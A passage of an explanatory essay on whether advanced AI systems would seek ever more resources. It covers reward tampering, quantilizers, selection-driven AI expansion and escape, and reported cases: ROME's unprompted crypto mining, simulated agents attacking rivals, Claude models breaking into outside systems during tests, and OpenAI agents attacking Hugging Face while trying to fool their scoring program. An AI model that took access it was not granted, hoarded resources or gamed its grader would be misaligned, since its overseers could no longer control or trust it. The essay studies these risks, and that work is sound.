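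From then on, the agent has reason to stop anyone from taking the paper away. Cohen and colleagues argue that it could always use more energy to raise the chance that the camera keeps seeing a 1, while people need some of that energy to grow food. In an article for general readers in The Decoder, they concluded that deploying such an agent "would likely be incompatible with the continued survival of humanity".

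No single reward can exceed 1, but the total over time can keep growing. Suppose the agent gets 1 point a year and has a 1% chance each year of losing control of the camera for good. It can expect about 100 points in all. Halving the risk to 0.5% doubles the expected total to 200, and each further halving doubles it again. An agent that adds up its rewards over an endless future therefore has a stronger reason to keep putting resources into defence than an AI that wants one correct count of its paperclips.

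The result changes if the agent gives less weight to later rewards. If each year's reward counts for 10% less than the one before, the expected total is about 9.2 points with a 1% annual risk and 10 points with no risk. Eliminating the risk then adds less than one point. Cohen and colleagues discuss such short-sighted designs, called myopic, among the possible remedies. But a myopic agent would be a poor choice for a project that takes years to produce results.

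The argument also assumes that the agent is trying to get reward. The Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents* raises the question of whether trained systems do this. A trained model's objective can differ from its training score, so the model may instead aim to finish its tasks, or may have no stable goal. The argument applies most directly to an agent that predicts its future rewards and picks the plan with the highest total. Even for that agent, energy can be useful but not worth taking from people.

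### Designs that try to make an agent stop

One proposal is satisficing, which means accepting any plan that is good enough instead of looking for the best. For example, an AI might accept any plan with at least a 95% chance of producing a million paperclips. It would then have no need to keep recounting them forever to be more certain of the total.

A satisficer that accepts any plan with at least a 95% chance of success could still try to take over every steelworks on Earth, because that plan may also meet the threshold. It takes whichever acceptable plan it finds first, so its safety depends on the order in which it searches. It might also build a maximiser to do the job for it, since that could be an easy way to reach 95%.

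Limited optimisation is meant to control how an agent searches for a plan. Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers* describes an agent that starts with a range of ordinary plans, such as those people might come up with. The agent ranks them by how well they would achieve the goal, then picks one at random from, say, the top 1%.

With this rule, no plan becomes more than a hundred times as likely as it was in the original range. If one human plan in a million involves breaking into other people's servers, the agent would choose such a plan at most once in 10,000 decisions on average. But an agent that makes 10,000 decisions a day could still break in once a day on average. Picking from the top 10% would lower the limit to a tenth of that, but the plans would be less effective. Choosing among human plans also won't help much if no person would come up with a plan that solves the problem.

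A risk-averse agent prefers a certain, moderate result to a gamble with the same average. It might therefore turn down the gamble on the world's factories, but only if it is quite risk-averse. If its utility is the square root of the number of paperclips, a million paperclips are worth 1,000 points and a 10% chance of 10²⁰ is worth a billion, so it still gambles. If its utility is the natural logarithm and failure leaves it with one paperclip, it keeps the million, because they are worth 13.8 points and the gamble only 4.6.

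Risk aversion can also lead an agent to seek more resources. An agent that expects its operators to switch it off already faces a risk, and it might seize resources as insurance. Cohen and colleagues have concerns about both quantilization and risk aversion as remedies.

Designers could instead penalise an agent for using resources. In the earlier example, a penalty of 1 point per chip would raise the deduction for each chip from 2 points to 3. The logarithmic agent would then stop at 333 chips instead of 500, but the linear agent would carry on because each chip still brings 5 points. A penalty of 4 points would stop the linear agent from taking any chips, so designers have to know roughly how much the agent values a chip. They also have to measure what it uses. If an agent could avoid the penalty by tampering with the meter or getting another company to run the chips, it would have a reason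 to use resources to hide its consumption.

### Minsky's machine and the proof of 2026

An older thought experiment gives an AI a problem with a definite end. People ask the AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and it turns the Earth into computers to help search for a proof. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns where a certain function equals zero, and it bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. LessWrong's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* describes a version with the whole solar system and says the idea possibly comes from Marvin Minsky. Bostrom also used it in *Superintelligence*.

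On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis found with Anthropic's model Claude. Finding it did not require turning the Earth into computing hardware. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof came as 17 million lines in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes four machine checks on a university's servers, which found no errors.

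Nobody outside Anthropic knows how much compute the proof took. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) calls computing power central to the result but notes that Alpöge hasn't disclosed the amount. In *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026), a number theorist writing as Persiflage suspected that Alpöge's success came partly from skill and partly from better models and more compute, but didn't know the proportions. The work took about six weeks, going by the timeline in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which runs from October 6 to November 16.

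In an earlier attempt, which Anthropic reported in August, a research version of Claude failed to prove the hypothesis but made progress on a related problem. It produced 31 million tokens, or pieces of words, and spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself.

Other recent proofs give a rough idea of scale. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026) estimates that AI systems solved nine open problems with an average of 2.7 × 10¹⁹ calculations and about $110 each. The Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow, took 6.5 × 10²³ calculations and $2.7 million. Binder calls such estimates highly uncertain, and they leave out the compute used to train the models. One chip doing 10¹⁵ calculations a second would need about 20 years for the Navier–Stokes solution, and 10,000 of them would need about 18 hours. If the Riemann proof had taken a thousand times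 as much computation, a million such chips, which would fit in a few data centres, could have done it in just over a week.

The proof shows that an AI can solve this problem without a planet's worth of computers. Anyone who took the thought experiment as an estimate of the problem's difficulty was wrong by a huge margin.

But the machine in the thought experiment took the Earth because it cared only about the proof and more computers made a proof more likely or quicker, not because it knew it would need the whole planet. The 2026 proof didn't test such a machine. Alpöge and Anthropic decided how much compute to use, so this was part of people's demand for AI, and nobody has shown that Claude had the proof as a final goal.

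In the August attempt, Claude behaved quite unlike Minsky's machine. It tried 650 ideas, none of which worked, and continued only after a staff member told it to try again. According to Anthropic, Claude was sceptical that it could make meaningful progress, and messages such as "keep going" seem to have helped. Claude's behaviour fits the stopping rule, since an agent that expects little from more effort should stop, although its expectations turned out to be too low. The attempt gives little evidence of what a model would do if it were more hopeful and could get more chips by itself.

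The thought experiment also depends on what the AI does after finding the proof. Williams notes that the proof could be wrong only if all the checking programs have unnoticed bugs. People can accept that doubt, but an AI that cared only about having a correct proof could keep building new checkers to reduce it. An AI trying to prove a statement that has no proof might never reach a natural stopping point.

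Yudkowsky drew a different lesson from the event, calling the hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI" in a post that Mowshowitz quotes. He reasoned that the methods should also make AI better at other testable work, including AI research. Williams thinks this could be right, but also that skill in mathematics might not carry over to much beyond mathematics and coding. They disagree about ability, and greater ability could lower c in the stopping rule without making a satiable goal unlimited.

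### One unlimited goal among many

The agents discussed so far each have one goal, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to care about "a hundred or ten thousand or ten million strange things". Many of these might be satiable, but they argue that the AI would still want as much of the universe as possible for any of its "open-ended preferences that aren't fundamentally satiable".

The arithmetic partly supports them. Suppose an AI has 99 satiable goals and one unlimited goal, which gains 0.5 points from every chip. Once the 99 goals have all the chips they can use, another chip still adds 0.5 points. If acquiring each chip subtracts 0.02 points, the AI keeps acquiring chips indefinitely, regardless of its 99 satiable goals.

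An AI with many goals is also more likely to have at least one that is unlimited. If each goal had an independent 1% chance of being unlimited, the chance of at least one would be about 63% with 100 goals and almost 100% with 10,000. However, a trained AI's goals would not be independent, because the same training produces all of them. They could all be modest if the training reliably led to modest goals, or many could be unlimited if it rewarded getting more.

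The main reply is that an AI will keep acquiring chips for its unlimited goal only if each chip adds more value than the AI gives up to get it. If getting a chip subtracts 2 points and the chip adds only 0.5, the AI stops once it has enough chips for its satiable goals. A weak desire for more can last a long time without affecting what an agent does, though it could start to matter if getting chips subtracted fewer points.

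The losses from adding chips include any damage to the AI's other goals. As in the model of Benson-Tilsen and Soares, a fixed amount of concern for people protects them only until the AI has enough to gain by disturbing them. If one of the 99 goals gave the AI 500 points for leaving people in peace, it would still disturb them to get 1,050 extra chips, because each chip would add 0.48 points after a loss of 0.02, for a total of 504.

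Concern for people works better if it grows with the harm done to them. If the AI lost 0.6 points for every chip it took from people, it would never gain by taking one, however many there were to take. An AI could also treat leaving people in peace as a rule that no gain can outweigh. In either case, it could still keep collecting chips that nobody else wanted.

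## Expansion through natural selection

Natural selection could also make AI systems expand, because the variants that capture the most hardware become more common whether or not they have any use for it. A goal that can be fully met with limited resources might keep an agent from planning further growth, but selection could still favor variants that expand.

### Lewontin's conditions

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin described natural selection in terms that cover more than living things. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, list Lewontin's three conditions:

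1. Individuals in a population differ in form or behaviour.
2. These differences affect how well they survive and reproduce.
3. Offspring resemble their parents in the features that matter for survival and reproduction.

AI systems easily meet the first condition, since companies build different models and users adapt them. They can meet the third in several ways. A copied model is almost identical to the original. Rana and Singh (2026) point out in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that an AI agent can also pass on its instructions, memories, tools and code.

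Reproduction is harder to define for a model than for a rabbit. When the question is about resources, a sensible measure of a model's evolutionary success is how much hardware runs it and its descendants. This measure would also count a system that gains hardware without copying itself. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* argues that populations can evolve by natural selection even if their members don't reproduce.

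Small advantages compound. Suppose 1% of a company's chips run a variant whose use grows by 10% more each round than its rivals'. After 49 rounds, the variant runs on more than half of the chips. If it starts on one chip in a million, reaching that share takes 145 rounds. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) proves in a more general model that selection can take arbitrarily long when the best variants are rare at first.

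In this example, selection changes what runs on the company's chips, but the company may end up with the same number of chips it started with. For selection to increase the number of chips, some variants must bring in new ones, perhaps by earning money that the company spends on hardware, and the new chips must run those variants. If the company uses the profits from one model to buy chips for another, the first model gets no additional chips.

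People's reactions also affect which variants do best. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) notes that the copies of an AI share infrastructure and weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour), so one failure can hit them all at once. Suppose half the rounds are quiet and operators crack down in the other half. A variant that grabs chips triples its numbers in a quiet round but falls to a tenth in a crackdown, while a restrained variant grows by 10% every round. After one round of each, the grabbing variant has shrunk to 0.3 times its original size and the restrained variant has grown to 1.21 times, even though the grabbing variant has the higher average growth factor (1.55 against 1.1). Selection would favour restraint here, as long as people kept cracking down.

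### From selection to selfishness

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that natural selection would probably turn AI systems against human interests. The argument, which Boudry and Friederich examine in detail, has roughly four steps:

1. AI systems will meet Lewontin's conditions. There will be many of them, some will spread faster than others, and developers will copy features of the successful ones.
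2. Competition will make this selection strong. Companies and countries that adopt the most effective agents will beat their rivals, so they will hand over more decisions and accept weaker safeguards.
3. Natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. Altruism evolves mainly towards relatives and towards those who can return a favour, and people would be neither to an AI far more capable than they are.
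4. AI systems will surpass people in ability and evolve much faster, so people will be unable to keep control of them.

A variant is "selfish" here if it increases its own numbers at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. It doesn't need to be very intelligent. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates mammals.

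The first step is easy to accept but proves little. Boudry and Friederich observe that ordinary products also vary, descend from earlier products and sell at different rates. The argument therefore depends mostly on the second and third steps, and in particular on who or what decides which variants spread. If customers choose an AI because it is useful and does what they ask, selfishness may be a disadvantage.

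Hinton's example of two chatbots competing for data centres is a shorter version of the argument. Each data centre helps the more self-interested chatbot get the next, so a small initial difference could grow large. But in this example, the chatbots can already take data centres for themselves. If the owners decide which chatbot gets them, the one they prefer will win, and that may be the less self-interested one. In his second step, Hendrycks tries to explain how owners could gradually give up this power to keep ahead of their competitors.

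### An economy of machines that copy themselves

The economists Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, study a case in which the owners never give up control of the plug. Their model has three goods: hardware, electricity and a consumption good, which stands for everything people want to consume. If the economy uses H units of hardware and E units of electricity, it produces F(H, E) units of output. Each unit of output can be either new hardware or consumption goods. The hardware has to be replaced every round, so people can consume

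C = F(H, E) − H

The supply of electricity is fixed. As an illustration, let it be 100 units and let F(H, E) = 4HE / (H + E).

| Machines | Total output | Output needed to replace machines | Goods left for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 133 | 50 | 83 |
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| 200 | 267 | 200 | 67 |
| 300 | 300 | 300 | 0 |

Each extra machine adds less than the last because all the machines share the same electricity. People are best off with 100 machines. With 300, the economy needs all its output just to replace its machines.

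Firms decide how much electricity to give each machine, but the machine's software determines what it makes with that electricity. Ely and Szentes describe the software by a number, h. The machine uses its first h units of output to build new machines, each with a copy of its own software, and the rest to make consumption goods. People are best off when h = 1. In the example, each of the 100 machines then gets one unit of electricity and produces two units of output, one copy of itself and one consumption good.

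Suppose a copying error creates a few machines with h = 1.1. With the same electricity, each makes 1.1 copies of itself and only 0.9 consumption goods. Whether these mutants spread depends on how firms treat them, which depends on prices.

At the efficient point in this example, a consumption good, an ordinary machine and a unit of electricity each cost 1. A firm pays 2 for a machine and its electricity, sells the copy and the consumption good for 2, and breaks even. If buyers can read the software, the price of mutants can fall to zero. A firm with a mutant would then earn 0.9 from consumption goods and nothing from the copies, but would still pay 1 for electricity. The firm does better to leave the mutant unplugged, so the mutant makes no copies and dies out. If mutants sold for as much as ordinary machines, firms would have no reason to treat them differently, and the mutants would spread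 even though everyone could identify them.

If buyers can't tell the machines apart at all, mutants get as much electricity as the others and their numbers grow by 10% a round. Ely and Szentes prove that the only stable outcome is then the last row of the table, where machines make only machines and people consume nothing. Each of the 300 machines gets a third of a unit of electricity, just enough to build one replacement. A mutant that made some consumption goods would build less than one copy of itself and disappear. A mutant with a higher h couldn't do better, since all output already goes into copies.

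### Why small errors spread

Ely and Szentes find that, contrary to what one would expect, a partial view of the software doesn't give partial protection. In this version of the model, buyers see a reading for each machine, which is the number of machines it has built plus a random error between −a and a. An ordinary machine builds one, so its reading lies between 1 − a and 1 + a. A reading above 1 + a can only come from a mutant.

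Suppose people destroy all the copies that a mutant has made whenever its reading gives it away. Let G(x) be the probability that the random error is no more than x. A mutant that builds h copies goes undetected with probability G(1 + a − h), so the number of copies it can expect to survive is

h × G(1 + a − h)

The mutant spreads if this is more than 1. Ely and Szentes then ask how the number changes when h rises slightly. With g for the probability density of the error, which measures how likely the error is to fall near a given value, the rate of change is

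G(1 + a − h) − h × g(1 + a − h)

The first term is the gain from building more copies, and the second is the loss from a higher chance of detection. When h is just above 1, the first term is close to 1 and the second is close to 0, so the gain is larger. A slight mutant is detected only when the error is close to its maximum, which is very rare.

For example, let a be 0.1, and let errors become steadily rarer towards the two limits.

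| Copies built (h) | Chance of detection | Expected surviving copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1.001 | 0.005% | 1.0009 |
| 1.01 | 0.5% | 1.005 |
| 1.05 | 12.5% | 0.92 |
| 1.1 | 50% | 0.55 |

Mutants that cheat a lot die out while those that cheat a little spread, because halving the excess halves a mutant's advantage but divides its chance of detection by four. Some mutant will therefore cheat little enough to gain, however small a is. Ely and Szentes conclude from this that "even the slightest departure from perfect transparency" leaves a single stable equilibrium, with no human consumption.

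### What the model leaves out

The theorem doesn't specify how fast this happens. In the example with a = 0.1, the most successful mutant takes about 140 rounds to double its numbers. If the readings were ten times as precise, it would take about 14,000. At one round a year, people would have a very long time to notice that they were getting fewer goods. Mutants would spread faster if people punished them less severely. Better monitoring doesn't change the final outcome, but it can still help a great deal in practice.

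The result also depends on the shape of the random error. Ely and Szentes assume a continuous density, so the largest possible errors are vanishingly rare. If all errors between −0.1 and 0.1 were equally likely, a mutant with h = 1.01 would have a 5% chance of detection and would leave only 0.96 surviving copies on average. Under the same harsh treatment, no mutant in this example would spread.

The model also assumes that people act only on proof. Because mutants are rare, buyers assume a machine is ordinary whenever an ordinary machine could have produced its reading. The model has no regulator who might be more suspicious. Suppose that, in the example where large errors are rare, a regulator destroyed all the copies built by any machine with a reading above 1.095. A machine that builds 1.005 copies would then just replace itself. One that builds 1.015 would leave 0.995 surviving copies,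 and one that builds exactly 1 would leave 0.999, so both types would slowly disappear. The regulator would wrongly destroy about one machine in 200, and people would keep nearly all their consumption goods.

People in the model also can't change the software or go back to running production themselves. This matters most at the end, when the prices of machines and electricity have both fallen to zero. That outcome is stable only because no one can run even a single machine by hand, turn free electricity into consumption goods and sell them at a profit.

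Finally, every machine puts its own software on the hardware it builds. Ely and Szentes mention robots that build robots and AI that helps train AI as real counterparts. AI is already commonly used to help train AI, and a model could pass on some of its habits to a successor it helps train. But if an AI helped Meta get more chips for Hyperion, Meta would still decide which model ran on them. Lewontin's third condition holds only weakly, because an AI that helps get hardware won't reliably be the one that runs on it.

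The model describes how machines could crowd out human consumption even if they want nothing, use no force and never escape their owners. In the example, the machines triple in number without using more electricity, so the model supports the idea that AI might expand, but not that expansion must take ever more energy.

### Breeders and docile machines

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems can meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. They use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's concept of a "Darwinian space". He compares evolving populations along dimensions such as how accurately individuals copy themselves, how smoothly small changes affect success, and how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck.

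Typical Darwinian evolution proceeds by many small changes, and each individual inherits its features from only a few parents. AI developers, by contrast, borrow ideas from rival companies and sometimes redesign a system from scratch. Boudry and Friederich think the most important dimension is how far intelligent agents direct the process. Directed selection can meet all of Lewontin's conditions and still produce very different results from blind selection.

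Dogs are the main example of domestication. Breeders have killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding, so many breeds have become meek and obedient. Domestication here means that people control reproduction, and by that standard AI is still domesticated. GPT-4 didn't produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making slightly different copies of itself. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* likewise argues that people select AI for usefulness, which makes it submissive and inclined to flatter its users.

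Competition between companies doesn't have to undermine this. Airlines compete, yet flying has become much safer because passengers and regulators punish airlines for accidents. Boudry and Friederich note that the costs of the 1988 Lockerbie bombing, which revealed serious security failures at Pan Am, contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. They admit that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft, since it has many more uses and its designers don't fully understand how it works. But breeders didn't understand genetics either, and they mostly got the traits they selected for, although some of their potatoes turned out poisonous.

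They also warn that "domesticated" doesn't mean safe. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill.

Domestication doesn't keep populations small either. People and their livestock make up more than 96% of the total mass of mammals, according to the same paper. Cattle are docile, and there are a great many of them because people breed and feed them. Domestication could also lead to an enormous expansion of AI. That growth would come from people's demand for AI, and people could reverse it by choosing to run fewer systems. Boudry and Friederich's reply therefore weakens the argument that AI will become selfish much more than the argument that it will expand.

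They argue that a Darwinian route to deceptive AI would need many generations, each slightly more selfish than the last, without the designers ever responding effectively, and they know of no compelling reason to expect this. Ely and Szentes's model also gives some reason to doubt this view, because it describes a very similar process. The selectors are human, want only profit, and miss each small change because it looks like random error. Since a suspicious regulator could stop the process, the model shows how directed selection might fail, but not that it is likely to.

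### From directed to undirected selection

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a warning about AI that can evolve. The abstract, reproduced in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, where people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises without people directing it. The three researchers think that controlling breeding gives people less protection with AI than it does with dogs. Animal breeders selected for traits that didn't affect their control over the animals, but developers select AI for intelligence, which could help it escape control.

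Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (May 2026) that chess programs have become far better than any human player without becoming harder to control. This is a fair objection to the idea that ability alone produces a wish to escape. But a chess program can only choose moves, so this is weak evidence about agents that can write code and rent servers.

Another dispute concerns AI models that anyone can download and modify. Müller and colleagues see the development of these models as closer to an ecosystem, because no one is in charge. Boudry compares it to the thousands of farmers who produced medieval crop varieties. On this view, the people who modify the models are still breeders, and their different tastes make it less likely that all AI will develop in the same direction. If some of them select chatbots for keeping users hooked, Boudry blames the human pursuit of profit,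 as with cigarettes. That may be right about responsibility, but the outcome is still a concern, because a chatbot that wins users by prolonging conversations also uses more computing power, even if no breeder intended that.

Two computer experiments show the difference between undirected and directed selection. In Tierra, small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time in a closed environment, and no one chooses the winners. This clearly selects for capturing computing resources, and parasites and arms races have evolved. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a language model rewrites coding agents, and the agents that do well on coding tests produce further versions. Boudry points out that people chose those tests, so the process is still a form of breeding.

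In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) add that breeders of complex AI can test only its behaviour, so they may miss rare but catastrophic faults. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves, an ability that could lead to an ecosystem. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry replies that dog breeders couldn't see genes either, and that today's models don't get copied more when they deceive successfully. Boudry still supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

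Rana and Singh propose checking whether a system has every part of an evolutionary loop: the ability to create new instances by itself, features that persist from one instance to the next, a source of variation, pressure that favours some variants, and access to the outside world. A program that copies itself perfectly can spread but can't adapt. An agent that rewrites its own instructions leaves no descendants if its operator deletes everything after each job.

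An AI could complete the loop by escaping, or a person could release it on purpose. People might also let it happen gradually. Suppose a company lets its agents spend their earnings on servers for copies of themselves. An agent that earns $12 for every $10 of server costs can expand its copies by 20% a round, while one that earns $8 runs out of money. The company no longer chooses which agents multiply, although it could still end the scheme. Rana and Singh would prohibit agents from acquiring cloud computing on their own or deploying themselves without supervision, and would require developers to keep records of each agent's ancestry.

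Once such a population existed, attempts to remove it could make it harder to remove, as antibiotics do with bacteria. Suppose the number of copies doubles each week and defenders then delete 60% of them. The population shrinks to 0.8 times its size each week, but a variant that loses only 45% grows to 1.1 times its size and soon makes up most of the remaining copies. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports that Müller and colleagues therefore want human control over AI reproduction to be absolute. Defenders could eliminate the population without catching every copy each week if they kept every variant shrinking until it died out, but the longer that took, the more chances there would be for a resistant variant to appear.

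Boudry expects an arms race that neither side wins, as with computer viruses, and notes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. But most computer viruses reproduce without any variation, as Boudry and Friederich themselves mention, so decades of fighting them give limited experience with programs that evolve.

Boudry and Friederich expect that a very capable AI that escaped human control would plan its own changes rather than leave its development to blind selection. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* finds that evolution is fastest when the agent directs it, provided the agent learns well enough. If so, how far such an AI expanded would depend on its goals and on what it had to give up to get more hardware.

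## Whether today's AI systems try to get more resources

AI agents can now write and run software for hours without supervision, so researchers can assess premise 1 by observing what resources the agents take when they can, rather than relying on theory alone.

### What would count as evidence

The clearest evidence would be a system that, without being asked, gained more computing power, money or access than its task needed or its operators allowed. Many apparent cases turn out to be something else.

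Some tasks reward taking resources. In 2019 OpenAI trained simulated agents to play hide-and-seek, and the hiders learned to collect boxes and lock ramps so that the seekers couldn't use them. The hiders lost points when a seeker saw them, so hoarding improved their score. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Fable 5 took part in price-fixing in a business test, although it had earlier described the practice as unethical. The test presumably rewarded profit, so the price-fixing is a sign of dishonesty, but not a sign that the model would seek money during an unrelated task such as sorting addresses.

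Careless pursuit of a task is harder to distinguish from resource-seeking. Anthropic calls a model "reckless" when it ignores explicit or common-sense safety limits, according to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the company's report on an earlier model. Suppose an agent has to speed up a slow program and runs it on a colleague's server without asking. It has taken computing power without permission, as Omohundro's chess robot does on a larger scale. Recklessness can therefore be a form of instrumental resource-seeking. But this behavior doesn't show that the agent would keep acquiring servers once the program ran fast enough. To judge that, we need to know what the agent used the server for, and whether it stopped seeking access once it could finish the task without the server.

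### The ROME report

One reported case seems to fit the definition well, but the evidence for it is thin. *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by a team linked to the Chinese technology company Alibaba, describes the training of ROME, an AI agent for programming and other computer work. Alibaba's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers. They included attempts to reach internal systems and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn digital money by doing calculations.

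The team first suspected a misconfiguration or an outside attack. But the violations kept happening, and they coincided with times when the agent was running code. The team concluded that the agent had diverted graphics processors from training to mining cryptocurrency, although no one had prompted it to do so and no task required it.

Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) brought the story to a wider public. The team calls the behaviour an "instrumental side effect" of training but doesn't say what the money would have been for, how often the mining happened, or how much computing power it used.

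A post on the forum LessWrong, *The first confirmed instance of an LLM going rogue for instrumental reasons*, asserts that the model sought money to help with its assigned task. Commenters objected that the researchers never give this motive. They also discussed other explanations, such as an outside hacker, an employee using the model to mine coins, or the researchers lying about the incident. One commenter noticed that the incident appears in the part of the paper about preparing training data, so the model that mined coins may have been one of the older models whose work ROME learned from.

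Another commenter quoted a follow-up, attributed to Alibaba, which said that a model had been asked to investigate unusual processor use on a server and "decided to simulate a cryptocurrency miner" to create a suspicious process. If so, the model created the miner for its task, and the miner isn't evidence of resource-seeking. This would explain why nobody mentions a use for the money, but it fits poorly with the team's statement that the task didn't require the behaviour. Until the team publishes its logs, the ROME incident is a good reason to look for resource-seeking but doesn't establish that it occurred.

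### Agents that forage for energy

Simulations give researchers more control over what the agents need and what they can take. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put agents based on eight language models into a simulated world of 30 by 30 squares. An agent uses 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stand still, and it dies when it has none left. Agents can gather energy, share it, use 150 units to produce an offspring, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. Their instructions describe the world and the possible actions but set no goal.

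In a version with plenty of energy and no attacks, the agents multiplied exponentially over 200 steps. Masumori and Ikegami ran this version only with GPT-4o-mini, because the growing population made it expensive. Most agents reproduced soon after they had the necessary 150 units of energy, while a minority built up larger reserves first.

Another experiment capped the population at 60. Agents running GPT-4.1-mini mostly stayed where they were once they had plenty of energy and could no longer reproduce, much like an agent with a goal that can be fully satisfied. Agents running GPT-4o kept exploring under the same rules.

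Masumori and Ikegami tested how agents behave when energy is scarce by placing two side by side with 20 units of energy each and no more to gather. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials and two Gemini models in 50%. The other five models, including GPT-4.1 and two versions of Claude, never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83.3% of trials. When the instructions presented the situation as a game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7%.

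These percentages are less precise than they look. The averages and spreads in the results fit six trials per condition, which would mean GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials, and in one of six in the game version. If the wording made no difference, a gap at least this large would still occur about 8% of the time. The direction of the change still counts slightly against the idea that GPT-4o attacked only because it took the simulation for a game.

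The models may still have been imitating their training data, which contains much writing about creatures that forage, breed and fight when food runs out. The instructions also included reproduction and attack on a short list of actions. Nobody had forbidden attacks, so the agents stayed within what their operators allowed. The differences between the models are more informative, because if seeking resources came automatically with ability, it would be odd for GPT-4o to attack so often and the newer GPT-4.1 never to do so.

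### One model tested throughout its training

Training that makes a model better at reaching goals might also teach it instrumental goals. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) looked for this in OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small model whose developers have released copies from many points in its training. The model learned first from example answers, then from comparisons between better and worse answers, and finally through reinforcement learning on problems where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding.

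Alparslan and colleagues gave 16 of these copies the same 76 tasks from the InstrumentalEval benchmark. GPT-4o then judged whether each response contained reasoning that instrumental convergence predicts, such as planning to avoid shutdown.

| Point in training | Responses with such reasoning (of 76) | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| After example answers | 19 | 25.0% | 16–36% |
| After comparisons | 29 | 38.2% | 28–49% |
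| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 35 | 46.1% | 34–58% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 17 | 22.4% | 13–32% |
| Final model | 9 | 11.8% | 5–20% |

Between the first copy in the table and the final model, the model stopped producing such reasoning on 13 tasks and started producing it on 3. If changes in both directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time. In a larger version of the model, the rate fell from 35.5% to 22.4% over the same period.

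The height of the peak is doubtful because a second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on only 55% of the responses at step 200, compared with about 69% on average. The drop at the end is better supported, since the judges agreed on 88% of the final model's responses. Part of the drop could still come from the limit of 1,024 tokens per response, because a model that has learned to reason at greater length would more often reach the limit before answering.

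The benchmark also has no category for acquiring resources. Its six categories are evading shutdown, hacking computers, running copies of itself, hiding unwanted behaviour, pretending to be aligned, and deception. Hacking and self-copying could bring in computing power, but the model only writes about doing these things. The experiment is therefore better evidence about training than about resources, because it shows that more reinforcement learning doesn't always produce more instrumental reasoning. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that training against an automatic checker may narrow a model's behaviour to whatever solves the problem, and that broader kinds of reinforcement learning might have a different effect.

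### Break-ins during security tests

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both found that their models had entered other organisations' real computer systems during security tests, although nobody had asked for that access.

Anthropic examined four incidents involving four Claude models and seven test runs of roughly 10 to 34 hours each. The models had to find a secret piece of information on a fictional company's computers. They were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

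Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository while trying to solve a task. It needed a phone number to open an account, so it looked for cryptocurrency and tried to use payment credentials to get one. This counts as resource-seeking because nobody had told the model to get money and it had no right to take it. But the search was brief, and when it failed, the model found a free alternative and went back to its task.

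Another model lost its assigned target when the test environment shut the machine down. While looking for it, the model broke into systems belonging to unrelated companies. Anthropic later replayed the run with new instructions that let the model end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. The model then quit every time within four turns of finding its target gone. If it had valued access for its own sake, or for later use, it would have had less reason to quit.

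Anthropic concludes that the models were reckless and reasoned in a biased way about whether their surroundings were real, but that they had no goals beyond the assigned task. Anthropic stands to benefit from that conclusion, and it has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. It also admits that in July it relied too much on the models' stated beliefs. The replayed run is stronger evidence because it depends on what the model did.

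Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as severe. But the search began by looking for signs of internet access, so it might have missed a model that took extra computing power inside the company.

OpenAI's incident was much larger, with about 700 of its agents taking part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how to fool the program that scored their test. OpenAI also says they were trying to complete its tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Some agents ran experiments that risked failing their own tasks because the results would help the others, which would be surprising if they put their own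 survival or resources first.

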